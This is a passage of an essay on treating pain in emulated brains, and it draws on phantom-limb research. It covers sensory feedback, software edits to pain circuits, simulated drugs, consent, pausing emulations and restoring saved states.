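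To match an emulation's nerve fibres to body parts, developers could borrow a method from prosthesis researchers, who stimulate through one electrode contact at a time and ask the patient where they feel it. But testing the roughly 1.3 million myelinated fibres in the dorsal roots at one per second would take about 15 days of the emulation's subjective time. Testing fibres in groups, or starting from a scan that traced the fibres into the body, would be faster.

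If unmatched stimulation works by suppressing pain in the dorsal horn, it probably wouldn't relieve limb pain in a brain-only emulation, which has no dorsal horn. Meaningful signals could still help if they work in the brain. This is a reason to link the signals to a simulated limb rather than send a steady tingle, even though that helps some amputees.

Targeted reinnervation has an equivalent in an emulation only if the emulation includes injured peripheral neurons. Suppose the donor had lost a leg and the developers copied the remaining nerves up to the stump. They could attach the cut fibres to a virtual muscle, but to reproduce the benefit they would need to model how the fibres grow and how contact with muscle reduces their abnormal firing. The emulation might then have to wait months for relief, as the British patients did, so it would make more sense to stop the abnormal firing directly.

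An emulation of a healthy person's brain has no such neurons, so a virtual muscle would help it move, not calm a damaged nerve.

### How good the signals must be

Crude signals may be enough to relieve pain. Feedback prostheses often produce buzzing or tingling instead of normal touch, and Gilmore's patients felt only tingling. More detailed signals do help people use a limb. Mariscal and colleagues report that, compared with simpler patterns, pulses designed to imitate the natural firing of touch fibres feel more natural, improve walking and require less mental effort. It isn't known whether these pulses also relieve more pain.

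There is little evidence about how delays in sensory feedback affect phantom pain. Rubber-hand experiments give a rough guide to how much delay makes a limb stop feeling like one's own. Shimada and colleagues (2009) found that the illusion of owning the hand weakened when sight and touch were more than about 300 milliseconds apart. Eon's virtual fly, which exchanges signals with its body every 15 milliseconds, would be well within that limit. But an emulation running at 100 times normal speed would experience a 3-millisecond delay as 300 milliseconds, so its virtual body would have to respond much faster.

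**Location.** Signals seem easiest to use when people feel them in the right part of the missing limb. Some prostheses instead vibrate against skin elsewhere on the body. This can improve walking, but users need a lot of training and have to concentrate harder. For pain, location may matter less, since Flor's patients improved with pulses they felt on the stump.

Relief can outlast stimulation in some people. Gilmore's team removed the wires after 60 days. Of the nine treated patients still in the study at one year, six had at least 50% less pain than before treatment, though by then there was no untreated group to compare them with. Moseley's patients still benefited three months after training. Feedback prostheses have been studied in too few people to show what happens after the feedback stops.

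An emulation could receive sensory feedback for as long as the software ran, so it might never need relief that lasts after the feedback stops. The main danger would be a fault that cut off the virtual body, particularly if the emulation's neural connections were fixed, so that it couldn't have learned anything from the earlier signals. Pausing the emulation until the link to the body was restored would be safer than leaving it running without one.

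## Blocking or editing pain in software

Operators could do several things for an emulation in pain more easily than doctors could for a patient. They could pause it, silence chosen input fibres, simulate a drug's action at its receptors, reduce activity in the circuits that make pain unpleasant, or restore a state saved before the pain began.

### Virtual painkillers

Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, researchers should assume that an emulated animal may suffer as a real one would. He proposed giving emulated animals virtual painkillers. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he says these might work far better than real ones: "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." The article points out that this assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. An emulated mouse with no pain signals could still be frightened or short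 of breath.

The proposal could mean either of two edits. One is to leave out pain signals from the body, which is like a nerve block. The other, which the article also mentions, is to bypass the brain's pain centres. This changes the emulated brain itself and is riskier, but it may be the only edit that works if the pain starts there.

### Silencing input fibres

A nerve block usually stops touch and movement as well as pain. Software could silence only the pain fibres and switch them back on at any time. If the pain depends on signals crossing the boundary, silencing those fibres should end it, as nerve blocks did for most of Vaso's amputees.

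Blocks don't always work, though. *Early and effective use of ketamine for treatment of phantom limb pain* (Shanthanna, Huilgol and Manivackam, 2010) describes a patient whose phantom pain resisted opioids and a continuous epidural block but disappeared after ketamine infusions on alternate days. The pain may have come from the spinal cord or brain, or the epidural block may have been incomplete.

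Silencing the signals that enter an emulation at its boundary can't stop pain generated inside it, because the neurons in its pain circuits still receive background input from the rest of the brain. If the signals stay silent for long, homeostatic plasticity could amplify that background input and make the pain worse. Silencing the wrong fibres could also cause distress. For example, losing signals from the lungs may produce air hunger.

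Silencing the pain fibres would still be a useful test, as nerve blocks are in patients. If an emulation still hurt with every pain fibre silent, its operators would know to look for the cause elsewhere, starting with the other input fibres.

### Imitating a drug

An emulation can simulate a drug directly only if it models the molecules the drug binds to. Morphine binds to opioid receptors, which make a neuron harder to excite and reduce the transmitter it releases. Gabapentin and pregabalin bind to part of a calcium channel and also reduce transmitter release. An emulation that represents each synapse as a single number has neither receptors nor channels, so its developers would have to work out which synapses the drug weakens and by how much.

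*Pharmacotherapy and non-invasive neuromodulation for neuropathic pain* (Soliman, Moisset and colleagues, 2025) pooled 313 trials. The table gives the number needed to treat, which is how many people must be treated for one more to get worthwhile relief than would with a placebo.

| Treatment | Number needed to treat | Plausible range | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stimulation of the brain | 4.2 | 2.3 to 28.3 | Low |
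| Tricyclic antidepressants, such as amitriptyline | 4.6 | 3.2 to 7.7 | Moderate |
| Opioids | 5.9 | 4.1 to 10.7 | Low |
| SNRI antidepressants, such as duloxetine | 7.4 | 5.6 to 10.9 | Moderate |
| Gabapentin and pregabalin | 8.9 | 7.4 to 11.1 | Moderate |

These figures cover neuropathic pain from many causes, and the evidence for phantom limb pain is weaker. *Pharmacological Therapies for Pain Management in Patients With Amputation* found no significant benefit over placebo from amitriptyline, gabapentin, morphine, magnetic stimulation or memantine, and ranked gabapentin last. The trials were few and mostly small, so they could have missed a real effect. Morphine did well in some of them, including a 2008 trial by Christopher Wu and colleagues of 60 people with stump or phantom pain, in which it relieved pain by 53% on average, against 19% for the placebo. According to a Japanese guideline,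 *Executive summary of the guideline for prescribing opioid analgesics*, opioids can reduce phantom pain for a short time, but there is too little evidence of a lasting effect.

Pain that starts in the brain or spinal cord is also hard to treat. According to *A Nutritional Supplement as Adjuvant of Gabapentinoids for Adults with Neuropathic Pain*, meaningful relief often amounts to two points on a rating scale at best. *Medications for Managing Central Neuropathic Pain as a Result of Underlying Conditions* describes an eight-week trial in people with spinal cord injuries, in which gabapentin did no better than a placebo and amitriptyline helped only some groups of patients. *A Systematic Review of the Interventions for Management of Pain in Patients* covers a trial of 40 people in which adding ketamine to gabapentin helped for only two weeks.

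A simulated drug might relieve pain better than the real drug does in people, where side effects such as sedation and constipation limit the dose. Software could avoid these side effects by applying the drug's effect only to chosen neurons, at any strength. But antidepressants and opioids probably work partly by suppressing pain signals in the dorsal horn of the spinal cord, which a brain-only emulation lacks, so a faithful simulation of the drug might relieve less pain than the real one. An emulation that can learn could also develop tolerance.

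### Stimulating the brain

Doctors can stimulate the motor cortex with implanted electrodes or with magnetic pulses through the scalp. *The effect of different transcranial magnetic stimulation protocols on pain scores* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 trials of magnetic stimulation for neuropathic pain. The average effect was large (0.86 standard deviations), but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.22 to 1.51.

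The benefit of magnetic stimulation may not last. In 2016, Alejandra Malavera and colleagues tested it on 54 people who had lost a leg to a land mine. Fifteen days after treatment, phantom pain had fallen by 53% with real stimulation and 23% with sham stimulation. At 30 days, the difference was no longer significant. For pain after a stroke, *Central Poststroke Pain* reports that magnetic stimulation, duloxetine and amitriptyline have the strongest evidence, though the long-term effect of stimulation is unclear.

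Deep brain stimulation uses electrodes inside the brain, often in the thalamus. Sandra Boccard and colleagues (2013) reported that it helped 39 of 59 patients with neuropathic pain, including most of the nine amputees. The study had no sham group, and two earlier multicentre trials had failed to meet their targets.

Operators could stimulate any neuron in an emulation without surgery, but they wouldn't know which neurons to choose, because it is unclear why stimulation relieves pain in people. Finding out by trial and error would mean testing bad settings on someone already in pain, and some settings might cause the emulated equivalent of a seizure.

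### Pain that no longer bothers the person

In a cingulotomy, a surgeon destroys a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex on each side of the brain. Afterwards, patients often say that the pain is still there but troubles them less. A 2016 review by Justin Sharim and Nader Pouratian found that more than 60% of patients had significant relief, though mostly in studies without a comparison group. But Ronald Cohen and colleagues (1999) found that patients also became less spontaneous and started fewer actions on their own.

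Stimulation may have a similar effect on how pain feels. In a small randomised trial, Scott Lempka and colleagues (2017) stimulated a brain region involved in emotion and motivation in people with pain after a stroke. The stimulation did not significantly reduce the disability caused by their pain, the trial's main measure, but it improved their mood and the emotional side of the pain.

Software could turn these circuits down by a fifth for an hour, whereas a surgeon's cut is permanent. This is probably the most promising way to treat pain that starts inside an emulation, because it doesn't require finding the generator. But the anterior cingulate also helps to direct attention and start actions, so even a mild edit could make the emulation passive.

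### Would an emulation without pain function worse?

Bradley and Saad object that disabling Emma's pain centre from the outset would probably damage her ability to function, which would harm her and make her less useful. They compare the difficulty of disabling pain without affecting other functions to that of changing a language model's behaviour in only one narrow area.

People born unable to feel pain are in danger because they can damage their bodies, but a virtual body need not burn or break, so these people support the objection less than they first seem to. James Cox and colleagues (2006) studied six such children from three families in Pakistan. All had bitten their lips or tongues badly when they were small, and most had broken bones or had bone infections. Another boy, whose case prompted the study, put knives through his arms as a street performer and died after jumping off a roof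 before the team could examine him. Yet the six children had normal intelligence and could feel touch, warmth and cold.

The mutation in these children disables a sodium channel that pain fibres need in order to fire, but leaves the brain's pain circuits in place. Their condition is therefore closer to silencing an emulation's pain fibres than to disabling a pain centre, so it doesn't directly test the objection. It suggests that a person can develop a capable mind without pain signals from the body.

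Pain asymbolia is a better test because the damage is in the brain. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues (1988) described six people who developed it after a stroke or head injury, all with damage to the insula. They could feel a painful stimulus but didn't pull away. They also didn't react to threatening gestures, and five of them ignored spoken threats. If an edit had the same effect, an emulation might not protect itself from someone who threatened to delete it. These patients had large brain injuries, so the loss of pain's unpleasantness may not explain all of their indifference.

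In 2019, Abdella Habib and colleagues described a more encouraging case, a 66-year-old Scottish woman who had felt almost no pain in her life, probably because a genetic change raised the level of a natural cannabis-like chemical in her body. She often burned herself without noticing and had memory lapses, but she was unusually free of anxiety and had lived an ordinary life.

Bradley and Saad's objection therefore applies strongly to removing whole brain regions, less strongly to a partial, temporary reduction in unpleasantness, and only weakly to silencing pain fibres. For an emulation in agony, relief could justify some loss of initiative.

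### Removing the report and leaving the pain

Bradley and Saad also point out that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which isn't the same as preventing suffering. If a program searched for edits that stop an emulation from complaining, it would count an edit that disconnected pain from speech as a success, just like one that removed the pain.

Some doctors made a similar mistake in the 1940s, when they believed that curare, which paralyses muscles, also made patients unconscious. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with curare. He reported afterwards that he had been awake throughout and that the drug had not relieved pain.

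Operators could copy Smith's test by briefly switching an edit on, then switching it off and asking the emulation what it had felt. If the edit had blocked only the report, the emulation should remember being in pain and unable to say so. This wouldn't work if the edit also blocked memory, as some sedatives do, so operators could also check whether, during the edit, the emulation concentrated better or still avoided whatever made the pain worse.

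Looking for "pain activity" in an emulated brain would not be enough to tell whether the emulation is in pain. Tim Salomons and colleagues (2016) scanned two people born unable to feel pain while pressing a sharp probe against their skin. The usual "pain" regions responded much as they did in healthy people, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is in pain. If developers had edited the emulated brain, it might also be in pain without that activity.

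### Consent

Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could change an emulation's mental states. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* proposes that emulations should have a right not to have their code changed against their will. This right would let an emulation refuse pain relief, as a patient can.

Bradley and Saad explain why valid consent would be hard to get from Emma. She can't consent in advance to the process that makes her able to consent. Her developers also deceive her during testing, so her consent wouldn't be informed. And because the process keeps altering her mind, consent at one stage might not carry over to the next.

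An emulation of a particular adult avoids some of these problems, because the donor can leave instructions before the scan. But the donor can't know what being an emulation will feel like, and the emulation may disagree with the instructions. Agreement after an edit is also weak evidence, since someone who has stopped minding pain has little reason to object. It would be better to ask the emulation while the edit is off. If it is in too much pain to answer, a reversible edit seems justified as emergency treatment, followed by a real choice as soon as the emulation can make one.

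Letting an emulation control its own pain relief would respect its wishes, but it might use the relief compulsively. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. The stimulation also aroused her sexually, and she used it all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. A dose limit agreed in advance could reduce this risk.

### Pausing

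The nearest human precedent for pausing an emulation is extreme cold. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) cites people who had no pulse or brain activity during hours of severe hypothermia and recovered without lasting harm. Surgeons sometimes deliberately cool patients and stop their circulation, for instance to repair the aorta. Memory and personality can evidently survive a complete halt in brain activity.

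A paused emulation should be safer than a cooled patient because its stored state doesn't decay. But the software would have to save the changing parts of the model, such as voltages and signals in transit, as well as its connections, or the emulation might restart abnormally.

Pausing an emulation stops its pain immediately, wherever the pain starts, which no other remedy is certain to do. But the pain will resume with the emulation unless someone has fixed the cause, and a pause that never ends has much the same effect as death. In the talk that Gizmodo covers, Sandberg asked whether to switch off an emulation with a life not worth living or store it indefinitely. MercatorNet quotes his warning that a duty not to switch emulations off could leave a large number of emulation "patients". Storing an emulation costs little compared with running it, so keeping these patients paused while researchers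 look for a treatment seems better than deleting them.

### Restoring a saved state

Suppose operators save a copy of Tom's emulation on Monday. On Wednesday the emulation begins to feel severe pain, and on Friday they replace it with Monday's copy. The restored Tom feels fine and remembers nothing since Monday. The suffering still happened, even though the Tom who experienced it no longer exists.

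Sandberg calls this kind of loss a "partial death" in his interview with Live Science and thinks it may not be as bad as ordinary death. Amnesia is the closest human comparison. Some sedatives leave people with no memory of a medical procedure, and hardly anyone thinks the person who underwent it has died. If identity depends on memory and personality, losing four days is minor, while losing ten years might be close to death. But a sedated patient's brain carries on, whereas Friday's Tom stops and an earlier copy starts. Someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken process would say that Friday's Tom has been killed, no matter how little memory was lost.

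Friday's Tom might also refuse, perhaps because he fell in love on Tuesday or simply does not want to end. Monday's Tom may have agreed to the plan, but Friday's Tom would lose his life or his memories. So it is doubtful that an emulation could validly agree to a painful experiment on the understanding that its operators would later delete the copy that suffered. Live Science also raises this case.

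Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem of wrongful destruction. More backups mean more potential people to whom developers have duties, and somebody must decide when to make a backup and what eventually happens to it. Operators are also tempted to restore backups for other reasons. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company keeps returning Emma to states in which she works well, and it could erase her complaints the same way.

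Restoring an earlier saved state may not cure the pain either. If the donor's brain was already sensitised at the time of the scan, every saved state includes that sensitisation. If the fault is in the software, the restored Tom will feel the same pain by Wednesday, and he won't know to expect it because he won't remember the first time. Operators should therefore keep a record that he can read, and fix the cause before restarting him. They could also pause Friday's Tom instead of overwriting him, but there would then be two Toms, and the paused one would still need treatment.
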